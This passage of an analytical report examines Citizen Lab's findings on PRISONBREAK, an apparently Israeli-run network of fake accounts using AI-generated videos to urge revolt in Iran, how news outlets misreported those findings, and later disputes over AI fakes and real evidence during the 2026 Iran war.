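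Megiddo treated the PRISONBREAK and Pahlavi networks as separate, and specified that the PRISONBREAK accounts were not the ones that had promoted Gamliel. The article did report some overlap. People familiar with Israel's Persian-language campaigns said that a few of the accounts on Citizen Lab's list had shown signs of taking part in the Pahlavi campaign too. These accounts occasionally used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi, shared Pahlavi's pictures and speeches, or called for the monarchy's return. The Pahlavi network also carried posts similar to PRISONBREAK's calls to march on Evin Prison.

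The hashtag is weak evidence of a common operator, because real monarchists also use it and a fake dissident account might use it to look more convincing. Megiddo did not report how many of the 53 accounts used it or how often. Citizen Lab's report does not discuss Pahlavi.

The article also had details about PRISONBREAK that the report left out. Megiddo counted almost ten Telegram groups linked to the network's X accounts, covering subjects such as the water crisis, failing infrastructure and corruption. One fake account posed as an Iranian woman and ran an Instagram page and a Telegram group for women, inviting them to share their stories in a "safe space". The report's appendix lists only one Telegram channel, Womens1404, which @KarNiloufar linked to in its profile.

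Neither publication established whether any real women responded. If they did, an unknown operator now holds their stories and perhaps their names, which could harm individuals more directly than a fake video with few viewers.

Fittarelli told the papers that autocracies commonly use such methods at home and abroad, but that "democratic governments should refrain from adopting the same methods". The comment assumes that a democracy was responsible, which the report could not prove. It would apply to both of the report's leading candidates, Israel and the United States.

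Megiddo pointed out that Iran does much the same to Israelis. Its fake accounts exploit arguments over Netanyahu, the cost of living and some religious Israelis' hostility to gay people. Israeli prosecutors also charged a young man whom Iran had recruited online during the war. They alleged that his handlers paid him and wanted pictures of missile damage.

### Five versions of the report

Articles from five of the outlets that covered PRISONBREAK show how accounts of the findings changed as they spread. CyberScoop, a US news site for the cybersecurity industry, focused on PRISONBREAK in *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*, as did Ynet, one of Israel's largest news sites, in *How an alleged Israeli AI influence campaign attempted to ignite revolution*.

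Dawn in Pakistan and L'Orient Today in Lebanon led with the monarchy, in *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025) and *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy*. On 7 October, the security expert Bruce Schneier blogged about the report in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025), where he summarized it in one sentence and copied Citizen Lab's five key findings.

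The table compares these five with the report and with Megiddo's article.

| Source | Who ran PRISONBREAK | How sure | Active from | Reach | Pahlavi campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fittarelli and colleagues | Israeli agency or closely supervised contractor | Most likely, but not conclusive | January 2025 | Limited engagement; tens of thousands of views for some posts | Not discussed |
| Megiddo | Israeli government or contractor | Very likely | Early 2025 | Some videos above 20,000 views, one above 60,000 | Separate, with some overlap |
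| CyberScoop | Israeli agency or subcontractor | "Likely" in the headline, stated as fact in the first sentence | 2025 | One call to march had 46,000 views; most failed | Not mentioned |
| Ynet | Operators with suspected links to Israel | Not definitive | January 2025 | "Relatively small" scale | Not mentioned |
| Dawn | Israeli government or contractor | Very likely | Early 2024 | No figures | Mostly separate in the text, merged in the headline |
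| L'Orient Today | Private contractor with Israeli support | "Reportedly" in the headline; no rating | Early 2025 | No figures for the network; gate clip "went viral globally" | Merged |
| Schneier | Israel | Probably | January 2025 | Quotes the report | Not mentioned |

The coverage was mostly sound on the main question. All five outlets linked the network to Israel, and most made clear that this was a judgement, not a proven fact. The outlets did worse on the details, including some that affect how strong the case against Israel looks.

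### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that did not

CyberScoop dated the Twelve-Day War to June 2023 instead of June 2025, and the strike on Evin to 24 June instead of 23 June. It may have confused the year of the war with the year most of the accounts joined X, which was 2023. By the dates in Citizen Lab's appendix, 34 of the 53 accounts did not yet exist in June 2023. Elsewhere the article implies the right year by describing the network as largely dormant "until this year", but the Iranian newspaper Iran Daily reprinted the text without correcting the mistake.

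One of Dawn's two errors about the accounts was to write that the network became active in early 2024. The date did not come from Haaretz. Megiddo's investigation there put the start early in "this year", meaning 2025, and L'Orient Today took the correct date from it. Citizen Lab had also been careless about the date. A short summary on its website described the network as "active since 2023", and so did the conclusion of the report by Fittarelli and colleagues, despite the report's own figures on the network's posts. The 2023 date does not explain Dawn's error either.

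Dawn's other error, that many of the profile photos were AI-generated, did come from Haaretz, where Megiddo made the claim. L'Orient Today repeated it. Fittarelli and colleagues had traced most of the photos to Pinterest. Some of those images could be AI-generated, but the researchers did not say so. NoonPost's Arabic translation was not the source of the error, since it appeared months after Dawn and L'Orient Today published the claim.

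Three newspapers reported the same detail, but all three got it from one article, so they don't independently confirm it. The coverage shows other traces of that article. Megiddo and Dawn both gave the report's title as "Prison Break", when it is *We Say You Want a Revolution*. Megiddo, Dawn and L'Orient Today all mentioned a fake video of one Iranian singer, when there were three.

Most of these slips are harmless, but one detail that the newspapers added affects the case against Israel. Megiddo wrote that the network's first post about explosions at Evin, at 11:52, came before the Iranian media reported the attack. Dawn and L'Orient Today repeated this. Citizen Lab's report does not make the comparison. The first bomb had hit the prison 35 minutes before the post, so posting ahead of the Iranian media is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than it sounds. Megiddo gave the approximate time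 of the first strike, but Dawn and L'Orient Today left it out, so their readers could not tell how long after the strike the network had posted.

Ynet shortened the timeline even more, writing that the fake video of the prison gate appeared "moments after" the strike began. The real gap was 48 minutes. Nobody could make such a video in moments, so Ynet's version would almost prove that the operators knew of the attack in advance.

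Ynet made the opposite error on attribution. It quoted the researchers as writing that the operation's scale was "relatively small for a nation known for its cyber and intelligence capabilities". It said they had also considered whether the operation was the work of an Iranian opposition group exploiting the war, or a trap set for dissidents by Iran's own intelligence service. Neither the quotation nor these two explanations appear in the report. They may come from an interview, but Ynet named no other source.

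Both ideas are worth considering, but the report did not rate either. Fittarelli and colleagues ruled Iran out in a note because it was the network's target, although a government that wanted to identify dissidents could have had a reason to pose as its own enemy. But such a trap would need a way to collect names, and the accounts mostly broadcast videos to the public. The women's Telegram group is the only known part of the operation that would be suited to collecting names.

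### The American possibility disappears

Neither the five outlets nor Megiddo's article reported that Citizen Lab had also given the United States a medium-high likelihood of running the network. Ynet said there were alternatives but listed the wrong ones.

The report's layout partly explains this. In the key findings, which most journalists would read first and which Schneier reproduced in full, the researchers say only that they reviewed "alternative explanations". The American rating comes much later, in the section on attribution. The closest anyone came to raising it on Schneier's blog was a reader's comment about earlier Stanford research into American fake accounts aimed at Iran.

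The outlets correctly reported that Israel was the leading suspect, but they left out the rating for the United States, which was only one step below Israel's. The omission made the judgement look firmer than it was and gave readers no reason to ask the US government about the network. CyberScoop contacted the Israeli embassy, but its article doesn't mention contacting the US government.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, instead understated the researchers' confidence in Israeli involvement. Its *Incident 1221* says that they assessed this involvement with "medium confidence". The researchers rated it as highly likely, and used "medium confidence" only for the link between PRISONBREAK and @TelAviv_Tehran, the account with an AI-generated presenter.

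### Two networks become one

Of the newspapers in the table, L'Orient Today conflated the two campaigns the most. It wrote that the fifty or so accounts Citizen Lab identified had spread #KingRezaPahlavi and worked together to amplify Gamliel's posts. Megiddo had said that different accounts promoted Gamliel, and that only some of the PRISONBREAK accounts had used the hashtag, and only occasionally. Dawn was more careful. It used the word "separately" to introduce Citizen Lab's findings and didn't mention the overlap between the campaigns until its last paragraph, but its headline and opening sentences linked both campaigns to the monarchy.

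The same confusion almost immediately reached a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, which collects news about AI incidents. The monitor's entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Promotes Reza Pahlavi on Social Media* (2025), says that Israeli-backed networks used deepfake videos, fake accounts and AI-made profile pictures to promote Pahlavi. This summary treats the two networks as one and repeats Haaretz's mistake about the photos. The page labels the summary as AI-written and notes that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

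Commentators then based arguments on reports that merged the two campaigns. The Greek newspaper To Vima described Haaretz's discovery as a massive campaign of deepfake videos calling for Pahlavi to become shah. The Pahlavi campaign used AI, but most of the deepfakes that made news came from PRISONBREAK, whose main theme was revolt.

*When Information Warfare Actually Works*, published by the Middle East Forum, a US think tank, attributed all the reported activity to one minister. It mocked "Gamliel's amateur hour operation" and credited Citizen Lab and Haaretz with exposing it. Neither had found that Gamliel ran any operation, though Megiddo's sources did complain of pressure to promote her. The think tank did not object to influence operations against Iran and wanted Israel to run better ones.

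The National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group, was concerned about Iranians abroad. NIAC's *Engineered Fear* discussed Israeli AI disinformation together with the violent threats that Iranian Americans received after the 2022 protests. PRISONBREAK's accounts could not have taken part in those threats at the time, because none existed before February 2023.

### Who covered the report and who did not

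Most of the coverage came from specialist outlets and from newspapers in or near the region. Haaretz, TheMarker and Ynet reported the story in Israel, Dawn in Pakistan, and L'Orient Today in Lebanon. CyberScoop and Schneier covered it for security professionals. Negar Mortazavi interviewed Fittarelli on her show, *The Iran Podcast*, in early November.

The largest international newsrooms seem to have given the report little coverage. No October article about it has surfaced from The New York Times, the BBC's English service, ARD, Sky News or Newsweek, all of which had used or referred to the fake gate video in June. Some may have mentioned the report briefly or on air, and Persian-language broadcasters may have given it more attention. The New York Times had already attributed the video to Israel in July, so it had less reason to treat the report as news.

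Most of the outlets that explained where the gate clip probably came from were much smaller than the ones that had spread it. People who saw the clip on a main news bulletin could easily have missed both the correction and the report.

In a footnote, Fittarelli and colleagues quoted a BBC spokesperson's response to Citizen Lab's questions about the counterfeit BBC Persian material. The spokesperson urged people to check links and web addresses to be sure that their news came from "a trusted source". That is sensible advice about a forged bulletin, but it would not have protected anyone from the gate clip, which the BBC had carried itself.

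## October 2025 to March 2026: how Israel, Iran and the Pahlavi camp answered

Israel is not known to have confirmed or denied running PRISONBREAK in the six months after Citizen Lab exposed it. The press office of the Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. No comment on PRISONBREAK is known from the Prime Minister's Office, the army, the Foreign Ministry or Gila Gamliel, the minister whose posts the separate pro-Pahlavi network had promoted. A statement in Hebrew may have gone unnoticed abroad. NoonPost's Arabic version of Megiddo's investigation has no Israeli reply either, though translators sometimes cut such passages.

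Israel's silence is weak evidence about who ran the accounts. The Israeli military had already declined in July to discuss psychological operations with The New York Times, and a government may refuse to talk about covert work whether or not a particular accusation is true.

Israel was also under little pressure to answer. Canada's foreign ministry had raised concerns directly with the Israeli government in 2024 about fake accounts aimed at Canadians, but PRISONBREAK was aimed at Iranians, whose government was Israel's enemy. If a contractor ran the operation, Israel could also deny involvement more easily. David Agranovich, who directs policy on such threats at Meta, told CyberScoop in 2024 that marketing firms help governments manipulate opinion without leaving their own digital traces.

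Israeli officials spoke more freely about Iranian accounts. After the June war, an Israeli ministry reported on a network of suspected Iranian bots, most less than 18 months old, that posted thousands of times a day. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel shared the findings with two US government departments, and the ministry urged X to suspend the accounts before the next flare-up.

### Pahlavi's answer to a different complaint

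Reza Pahlavi is not known to have commented on the Israeli-funded accounts that promoted him. He came closest at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, where he suggested that Iran's government was using online manipulation to fuel attacks blamed on his supporters. "They always try to play the divide and rule game," he said. The remark appears in a POLITICO column by Toosi (2026), *Why Iranians Are Increasingly Willing to Settle for Reza Pahlavi*.

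Pahlavi was responding to complaints that his followers threatened and insulted other dissidents. Haaretz's sources had alleged that people working from Israel were inflating his popularity, which is a different complaint. Toosi mentioned reports of that campaign but asked Pahlavi only about the tone of his aides and his plans for Iran. Pahlavi did not reply, but since Toosi had not asked about the fake accounts, his silence does not show that he declined to discuss them.

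Toosi thought the Iranian government had probably infiltrated Pahlavi's following. But much of the abuse came from people posting under their own names, including some of Pahlavi's advisers. In January Amir Etemadi, one of his top aides, accused people of censoring and distorting the nation's voice and warned them, "Your names have been recorded."

Two statements by Pahlavi, both reported later, concern related matters but do not address the operation. In November 2025 he swore two affidavits for lawsuits in a Canadian court, denying an accusation by Masood Masjoody, an Iranian-born activist, that he had directed cyberattacks on dissidents. The lawsuits did not concern Israel's network and effectively ended when Masjoody was murdered. Police charged two Pahlavi supporters, and Reuters found no indication that Pahlavi was involved. In July 2026 Pahlavi told Reuters, whose investigation The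 Jerusalem Post carried, that his past funding had come mostly from small donations, "without a single penny" of public or government money. Reuters could not confirm all of his sources of funding. Even if true, his statement does not contradict Haaretz, whose sources described Israeli money going to the people who ran the accounts, not to Pahlavi.

Pahlavi's aides accused Tehran instead. Saeed Ghasseminejad is a key aide who also advises the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank. In February 2026 he argued in *Target Pahlavi* that Iran had launched a disinformation campaign against Pahlavi because it feared a unifying figure.

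Some of Pahlavi's critics suspected Tehran of promoting him. After X began to show where accounts were based, the Middle East Forum's *Has Reza Pahlavi Become the Opposition to Iran’s Opposition?* claimed that the labels had exposed pro-Pahlavi accounts run by the Iranian government. The argument is that ordinary Iranians need virtual private networks, which hide their location, to get past the censors, while government users have special SIM cards with open access. A visible Iranian location is therefore suspicious, but it does not prove that the government runs the account. The Spanish news site Atalayar also reported in January that Iranian intelligence had infiltrated networks that amplified Pahlavi, citing an investigation by researchers it did not identify.

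Even if Iran promoted Pahlavi to split the opposition, Israel could also have promoted him to build up an alternative to the Islamic Republic.

### Iranian officials changed the subject

Within days of Citizen Lab's report, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, claimed on X that Israel, unlike Iran, paid people to spread lies online. He cited an apology from the CNN commentator Van Jones, who had blamed Iranian and Qatari disinformation for public outrage at pictures of dead children in Gaza.

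Most of the replies addressed the second half of that claim. Iran International's *Iran’s top diplomat wades into online row over murky Mideast influence ops* (2025) quoted dissidents who pointed to Iran's own paid "cyber army" and its internet shutdowns during protests. Nothing in the article indicates that Araghchi had mentioned PRISONBREAK. The outlet, a Persian-language channel based abroad, did not mention the network either, although it listed earlier Israeli operations. Toosi described the channel as very friendly to Pahlavi, but that may not be why it left PRISONBREAK out.

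The American group NIAC connected the two stories in *When Van Jones Blamed “Iranian Propaganda”*, which set Jones's remarks against the Citizen Lab and Haaretz investigations and acknowledged that Iran had targeted NIAC too. NIAC also exaggerated by stating as fact that Israeli operatives and contractors ran "armies of fake personas". Citizen Lab had listed 53 accounts and judged Israeli responsibility most likely but not proven.

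Neither Iran's Foreign Ministry nor its judiciary is known to have commented on the report, though a statement may exist in Persian. Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei complained in January 2026 of "falsehoods spread by the Zionist regime", but according to Iran International he was referring to press reports that Araghchi had sent a message to the American envoy Steve Witkoff. Citing Citizen Lab may have been awkward for Tehran, because the group had also exposed Iranian disinformation.

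### What Iran Daily cut

On 6 October, Iran Daily, an English-language paper owned by the state news agency, reprinted CyberScoop's article under the title *Israeli cabinet likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran* (Johnson, 2025). In print, it ran under a broader heading, *Exposing Israeli Ploys to Create Unrest in Iran*. The paper kept Johnson's byline and credited CyberScoop but changed the text.

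| CyberScoop's original | Iran Daily's reprint |
|---|---|
| Evin houses "political prisoners and dissidents of the Iranian regime" | Evin houses "political prisoners" |
| Groups such as Human Rights Watch have tracked "mistreatment, torture and executions" there | Cut |
| A video mixed AI imagery with "real footage of Iranian citizen repression" | The video had "AI-generated imagery" |
| Israel targeted "nuclear scientists" | Israel targeted "scientists" |
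| Israeli "hostages" held by Hamas | Israeli "captives" |
| The Israeli "government" | The Israeli "cabinet" |
| "The country", meaning Israel | "The entity" |
| Two Israeli firms sell to "government clients" | They sell to "cabinet clients" |

The vocabulary changes are political but have little effect on the findings. "Entity" is a common term for Israel among those who refuse to recognise it as a state. Somebody replaced "government" with "cabinet" even in references to the firms' clients around the world, where it makes no sense.

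The two cuts matter more. One removed the explanation of why a call to free Evin's prisoners might have appealed to Iranians. The other removed the detail that @KarNiloufar's second Evin video combined AI images with apparently real footage of officers abusing detainees. A reader of the reprint would learn only that the video contained AI imagery and could easily assume that the abuse was invented too. This is a small example of the liar's dividend, in which the presence of fakes leads people to dismiss genuine evidence.

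Otherwise the reprint was faithful. It kept the word "likely" in the headline, the line about "thousands of political prisoners", and even the network's slogans, including "The Islamic Republic has failed!" Iran Daily could use the article nearly whole because most of it already suited the paper's case. The editors chose the passage about the operators' apparent foreknowledge of the attack as the pull quote.

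NIAC's list of Persian coverage of the two investigations includes Radio Farda, Euronews, the Iranian outlet Nour News and BBC Persian, whose bulletins PRISONBREAK had faked.

### January 2026: "riots" and foreign agents

Protests broke out across Iran at the end of December 2025, as the currency collapsed and food prices soared. Pahlavi called for street protests on 8 and 9 January. The authorities shut down the internet on 8 January, and security forces killed thousands of demonstrators. An Iranian official told Reuters that month that at least 5,000 people had died. By 6 February, verified deaths exceeded 6,000 and some estimates were above 36,500. Pahlavi puts the number at 40,000.

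The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, followed how Iran's government and its supporters explained the unrest. Its *Axis of amplification* (2026) drew on nearly 800 English-language posts from Iranian state-linked accounts between 28 December and 17 January. The accounts barely mentioned the protests in English until the day of the shutdown, and after that they blamed foreigners. Over the whole period, they wrote "riots" about six times as often as "protests".

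On 9 January, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei accused the protesters of working for Donald Trump. President Masoud Pezeshkian made the narrower claim that the United States and Israel were exploiting the protests to escalate them. The Intelligence Ministry said it had seized equipment for "espionage and sabotage" and released footage that it said showed Mossad-backed agents arming demonstrators.

Iran's allies made similar accusations. Al-Manar, the news outlet of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, acknowledged that the protests had an economic cause but blamed US sanctions for it and foreign agents for the violence. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations called the unrest an example of "colour revolution" methods. Among Western supporters, the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes dismissed reports of up to 20,000 deaths as Israeli propaganda, and Max Blumenthal, founder of the left-wing site The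 Grayzone, wrote of Mossad-supported riots.

PRISONBREAK would have been useful to all of them, especially to the Russian state broadcaster RT, which suggested that Israel had fabricated evidence of Iranian abuses. Citizen Lab had documented faked Iranian footage and named Israel as the most likely culprit. But ISD recorded no one citing the network. ISD's data on state accounts were mostly in English and covered three weeks, so it could have missed a reference in a Persian speech or sermon.

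NoonPost published its translation of Megiddo's October investigation on 12 January, four days into the shutdown. The article discussed Citizen Lab's report but contained no claim about who had caused the protests. No Iranian official is known to have cited PRISONBREAK by name to explain them.

### Why a fake network is not proof of a foreign revolt

PRISONBREAK shows that somebody, most probably Israel, wanted Iranians to revolt in 2025. Concluding that foreigners caused the January 2026 protests would also require evidence that such messages reached the protesters and that these people would otherwise have stayed home.

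The known facts about the network suggest otherwise. Nobody is known to have answered its calls to march on Evin, and Fittarelli thought the whole campaign had failed to catch on offline. No one has published evidence of what its accounts did in December and January. X was also a poor way to direct a crowd inside Iran once the internet was off.

The network seems to have followed the protesters in the best-documented case of overlap with a real protest. Megiddo reported that Iranians really were calling on one another to chant from their balconies at 8 p.m., and that the fake accounts joined in and borrowed the hashtags. The dates in Citizen Lab's report fit this, because some of the recordings the accounts reused, genuine or not, had been online for days before the accounts began their balcony campaign. Dawn also wrote in October that the network had "co-opted authentic protest movements".

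Some of the evidence that protesters had their own reasons comes from Tehran's side. In February Iran International's *Leaked memo shows Iran Guards media plan to undermine exiled prince* (2026) described a document from Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Tasnim's strategists wanted audiences to believe that the United States and Israel had planned the protests on the ground, and that Pahlavi was a "puppet". But they also argued that many protesters were venting accumulated frustration with the Islamic Republic and did not much care for Pahlavi. If the anger was real and had built up over years, foreign planners did not have to create it. Only Iran International has seen the memo, so it is weaker evidence than a public statement such as al-Manar's admission about the economy.

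The Iranian government could make a stronger case about Pahlavi than about PRISONBREAK. He made his call from abroad, many demonstrators apparently chanted his name, and Toosi thought that television and online campaigns had helped his popularity. If Israeli-funded accounts made him better known, they may have added to the crowds who answered him. Nobody has measured that effect, and it would be hard to isolate because his family was already famous and the government had jailed or killed his potential rivals. Any such effect would still be foreign influence on people who already had reasons to protest. Evidence of it could support Pezeshkian's charge of exploitation, but not Khamenei's claim that the protesters were working for Trump.

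Raz Zimmt warned in October that Israel's embrace of Pahlavi would help Khamenei portray the opposition as a foreign project. The Tasnim memo, if genuine, shows that four months later Iranian propagandists were planning to do that.

### Iran's own accounts

While Tehran blamed foreign manipulation, researchers found fake or coordinated accounts supporting it. FDD's *Iranian Influence Operation Floods X With Anti-Protest Messaging* (2026) identified at least 289 accounts on X that posted identical Persian text within a minute of one another. The accounts mostly replied to other people's posts, which put their messages inside conversations about the protests. They acknowledged economic hardship but described the demonstrations as riots and Pahlavi as a "Zionist", and a few called for executions.

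Most of the accounts shared graphics with the logos of the Basij, the volunteer militia under the Revolutionary Guards, or of its online propaganda units. The accounts' activity fell sharply when Iran cut off the internet on 8 January, which is good evidence that the people or machines behind them were in the country. The logos are weaker evidence of who was in charge, since loyal volunteers could share them without orders.

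FDD counted more than 18 million views across over 30,000 posts, or roughly 600 per post. The most-viewed post drew more than 50,000, about as many as PRISONBREAK's most popular videos. FDD favours a hard line on Iran and employs one of Pahlavi's aides as an adviser, so it is not a neutral observer. But identical posts within the same minute are a concrete sign of coordination that other researchers can check.

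A second group, Golden Owl, reported a much larger network on 24 January. It examined nearly 8,000 account records and classed more than 7,500 accounts on X as part of a pro-Tehran network aimed mainly at Western opinion. About 500 accounts wrote the messages and more than 2,500 reposted them, according to Iran International's *Iran-linked influence campaign targeted Western debate on uprising* (2026). The article does not explain what the other 4,500 or so did.

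The accounts Golden Owl identified kept posting during the shutdown, which the group took to mean that their operators had privileged internet access or worked outside Iran. Many of the accounts did give locations in the United States, Britain or Germany. But sincere supporters living abroad would have kept posting too, and ISD found many real Westerners who repeated Tehran's line. The figure of 7,500 is therefore better read as the number of pro-government accounts, some of them coordinated, than as a count of fake Iranians. Golden Owl published some of its data so that others could check its work.

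The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Soon after the bombing began, Trump openly urged Iranians to take over their government, as PRISONBREAK's accounts had done under false names. An air strike killed Khamenei, but the government survived. False footage and claims about the war spread widely on social media. In March PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, examined how much of it came from Tehran. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described Iran's use of fake news sites, inauthentic accounts and proxy media. But many of the accounts that spread misinformation had no established link to the Iranian government.

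## April 2026: the findings return beside a different AI project

In the spring of 2026, people on every side of the war with Iran were calling genuine pictures fake. An X post with nearly five million views cited a supposed sixth finger in a recent video of Benjamin Netanyahu as proof that an AI double had replaced a dead or wounded prime minister. The video was real, as Chopra reported in *What's real anymore?* (2026). Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of small, freshly dug graves in the southern city of Minab, where US strikes had hit a primary school on the first day of the war. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Some opposition accounts abroad labelled the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026).

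Some accusers backed their claims with analysis that looked scientific. On 9 March an X account calling itself a research institute attacked a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran using error level analysis, which looks for parts of a picture that compress differently from the rest. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so its results were not evidence about the original photograph. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the thread still drew more than 600,000 views.

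These are cases of the liar's dividend, a term that dates from 2018. The accuser only has to raise a plausible doubt, and the witness or photographer then has to defend the evidence. By the time they succeed, many people have stopped paying attention. Alimardani and Rigot described the aim as creating "an interval of doubt".

Every exposed fake makes the next accusation of fakery easier to believe. PRISONBREAK had already produced a fake about a prison. Earlier in 2026, Iran International shared an AI video that supposedly showed political prisoners on their way to a Revolutionary Guards base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary correctly called the video fake, then used it to dismiss evidence about the treatment of prisoners in general. In April, a picture of eight real women gave Tehran another opportunity to dismiss such evidence.

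### Eight women and one known death sentence

On 20 April Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist, posted a collage of eight women's faces on X and wrote that Iran was preparing to hang them. The next day President Donald Trump shared a screenshot of the post on Truth Social and asked Iran's leaders to release the women. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Islamabad within hours, and Trump extended a ceasefire that day. The White House repeated the appeal on X, and the State Department translated it for its Persian-language Instagram account.

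Iran's judiciary called the story "fake news" and said that some of the women were already free and the others faced prison at most. On 22 April Trump announced that Iran had called off the executions at his request, and that it would free four of the women at once and sentence the other four to a month in prison. The judiciary's news agency, Mizan, denied that Tehran had made any concession and accused Trump of inventing achievements because he had none on the battlefield (Chiacu and Nichols, *Trump says eight Iranian women won't be executed, Iran disputes entire account*, 2026). Trump and Tehran had a similar dispute in January. According to PBS, Trump repeatedly claimed that Iran had halted 800 executions, and Iran's top prosecutor called the number completely false.

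Two investigations compared the April claims with what rights groups knew. For *Trump Truth Social Post Does NOT Show '8 AI-Generated Women' Facing Execution*, Payne (2026) obtained a list of the eight cases from Iran Human Rights, a group based in Oslo. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) added details from other organisations.

| Woman | Her situation in April 2026 |
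|---|---|
| Bita Hemmati | Under a death sentence from a revolutionary court in Tehran |
| Mahboubeh Shabani, 33 | In prison in Mashhad on a capital charge, for carrying wounded protesters on her motorcycle |
| Diana Taherabadi | In the juvenile section of a prison in Karaj, under threat of a death sentence; 15 at the time of her arrest |
| Ghazal Ghalandari, 16 | No news since her arrest in Yasuj in January |
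| Ensieh Nejati | No news since her arrest in Darab on 10 January |
| Panah Movahedi, 24 | Missing since a protest in Tehran on 9 January |
| Venus Hossein-Nejad, 28 | Free on bail after a forced confession on television |
| Golnaz Naraghi, 37 | Free on bail; an emergency doctor |

Trump's account does not fit these cases. Iran Human Rights knew of only one death sentence among the eight women. Two of the women were already on bail and the family of another did not know where she was, so Iran could hardly release them. Alimardani found no rights group, court filing or reporter behind Trump's division of the women into two groups of four.

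The judiciary's account was also false, although it was right that some of the women were free, and no evidence has emerged of eight hangings planned for that night. A court had sentenced Hemmati to death only days earlier, and prosecutors had charged Shabani with "enmity against God", which can carry the death penalty. On 26 September Shabani's lawyer told her that she too had received a death sentence. Rights groups then released a recording of what they said was her phone call from prison, asking the world to help her and others, according to Al-Monitor's *'Do something,' begs Iranian woman after death sentence over protests* (2026).

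Trump's public appeal for Hemmati's release could also have harmed her, because the court had convicted her of acting on behalf of the "hostile government of the United States".

### How real women became "AI-generated"

The Iranian embassy in South Africa claimed that the women did not exist. The judiciary never made that claim, and could not easily have done so while announcing that it had released some of them. According to TRT World, the embassy wrote on X, "Hurray, Trump saved 8 AI-generated people." It then posted its own grid of eight women in headscarves, labelled as AI-generated, joked that Iran would execute them the next day, and thanked ChatGPT.

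Others had reached the same conclusion independently of the embassy. On 22 April an X user mocked Trump for begging Iran to spare "8 AI-generated women", the claim that Payne set out to check.

The collage did look artificial. The women had matching black backgrounds and unnaturally smooth skin, which Alimardani took as signs that somebody had used AI to retouch real photographs. Many viewers did not know or care that retouching a photograph of a real person differs from generating a face that belongs to nobody. Yakoby's record was another reason for doubt. On 9 April the activist had posted an image of the aftermath of January's killings, then deleted it after Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify pointed out nonsensical Persian shop signs and misshapen bodies.

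Alimardani's conclusion about the retouching is plausible, but it rests on how the pictures look, and the article doesn't report a forensic test. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1468* also describes the collage as AI-enhanced, but its only listed report is Alimardani's article, so the entry is not independent confirmation. The women's identities are better established. Alimardani wrote at one point that six of the eight could be verified as real, but the same article describes a case for each woman, and Iran Human Rights told Payne that all eight were real.

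The controversy therefore involved a false claim about executions, a true claim about a death sentence, and real portraits that somebody had probably altered. People who noticed the false claim or the signs of alteration could wrongly conclude that the women were invented, and the embassy encouraged them to do so.

### The company with the avatars

Another argument about Iranian women and AI was spreading on X at the same time. It concerned Generative AI for Good, a Tel Aviv consultancy that makes videos in which AI-generated faces deliver what it describes as survivors' authentic testimony. No evidence links the company to Yakoby's collage or to PRISONBREAK.

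Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech founded the company after a campaign that animated pictures of Israeli women murdered by their partners. Mlamdovsky Somech openly calls the technique deepfake, and said in an interview for CTech's *Generative AI for Good* that audiences should know exactly "what is fake, what is not". After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the company also began promoting what CTech called the Jewish and Israeli narrative. In one project it gave a voice to two children whom Hamas had held hostage in Gaza.

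Its project on wartime sexual violence, *Hearing Their Voices*, began in Geneva on 9 December 2025. The films combine footage from conflict zones with survivors' accounts, and show an avatar in place of each survivor. The JC (2025), a British Jewish newspaper, reported that synthetic voices deliver the testimony in English and are meant to preserve the tone of the original. The project has covered Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Israel and Rwanda as well as Iran.

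The Iranian film came out on 9 March 2026, ten days into the war. In it, a woman using the pseudonym Maral describes her arrest during the January crackdown and a week of group rape in detention. She says some of her attackers spoke Arabic and others were Afghan, and that she later came to believe they belonged to the Fatemiyoun militia. Generative AI for Good released the film with Iran House, an organisation for survivors of trauma and political violence, ahead of a side event at the UN's annual meeting on women's rights in New York. Kayhan Life's *‘I Am Not Afraid’* described the film as one of the first public accounts by a survivor of the crackdown.

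The makers have not described the voice consistently. According to Kayhan Life, the film hides Maral's face but keeps her "real voice". Leibowitz wrote in *ElevenLabs partnership with Generative AI for Good launched at United Nations* that the project uses anonymised, AI-generated voices so that nobody can recognise the survivors. Leibowitz works for ElevenLabs, which supplies the voice technology free of charge. Both could be true if the Persian version uses a survivor's own voice and the English version a synthetic one, or if the Iranian film was an exception. Since a voice can identify someone, the company should specify which parts of each recording are real, as it promises audiences it will.

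The claim that the words are authentic depends mostly on the makers' own account. SIMA Studios' *Hearing Their Voices* (2026), the page for an award the project won, states that the company collected every testimony ethically and with informed consent, but it describes no outside check. A lawyer or doctor could examine Maral's account without publishing her name, but no independent confirmation has appeared. Nobody has produced evidence that she or her testimony is invented either.

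The project's partners give it some credibility, though less than their names suggest. UNITAR's *AI for Peace* (2025), the programme for the Geneva event, lists the UN's training institute and the Kigali Genocide Memorial as co-organisers, and Microsoft, Save Ukraine and the Swedish Women's Lobby among the co-sponsors. Their support makes it harder to portray the whole project as an Israeli military operation. But the programme does not mention anyone verifying testimonies, and the Iranian film came three months later.

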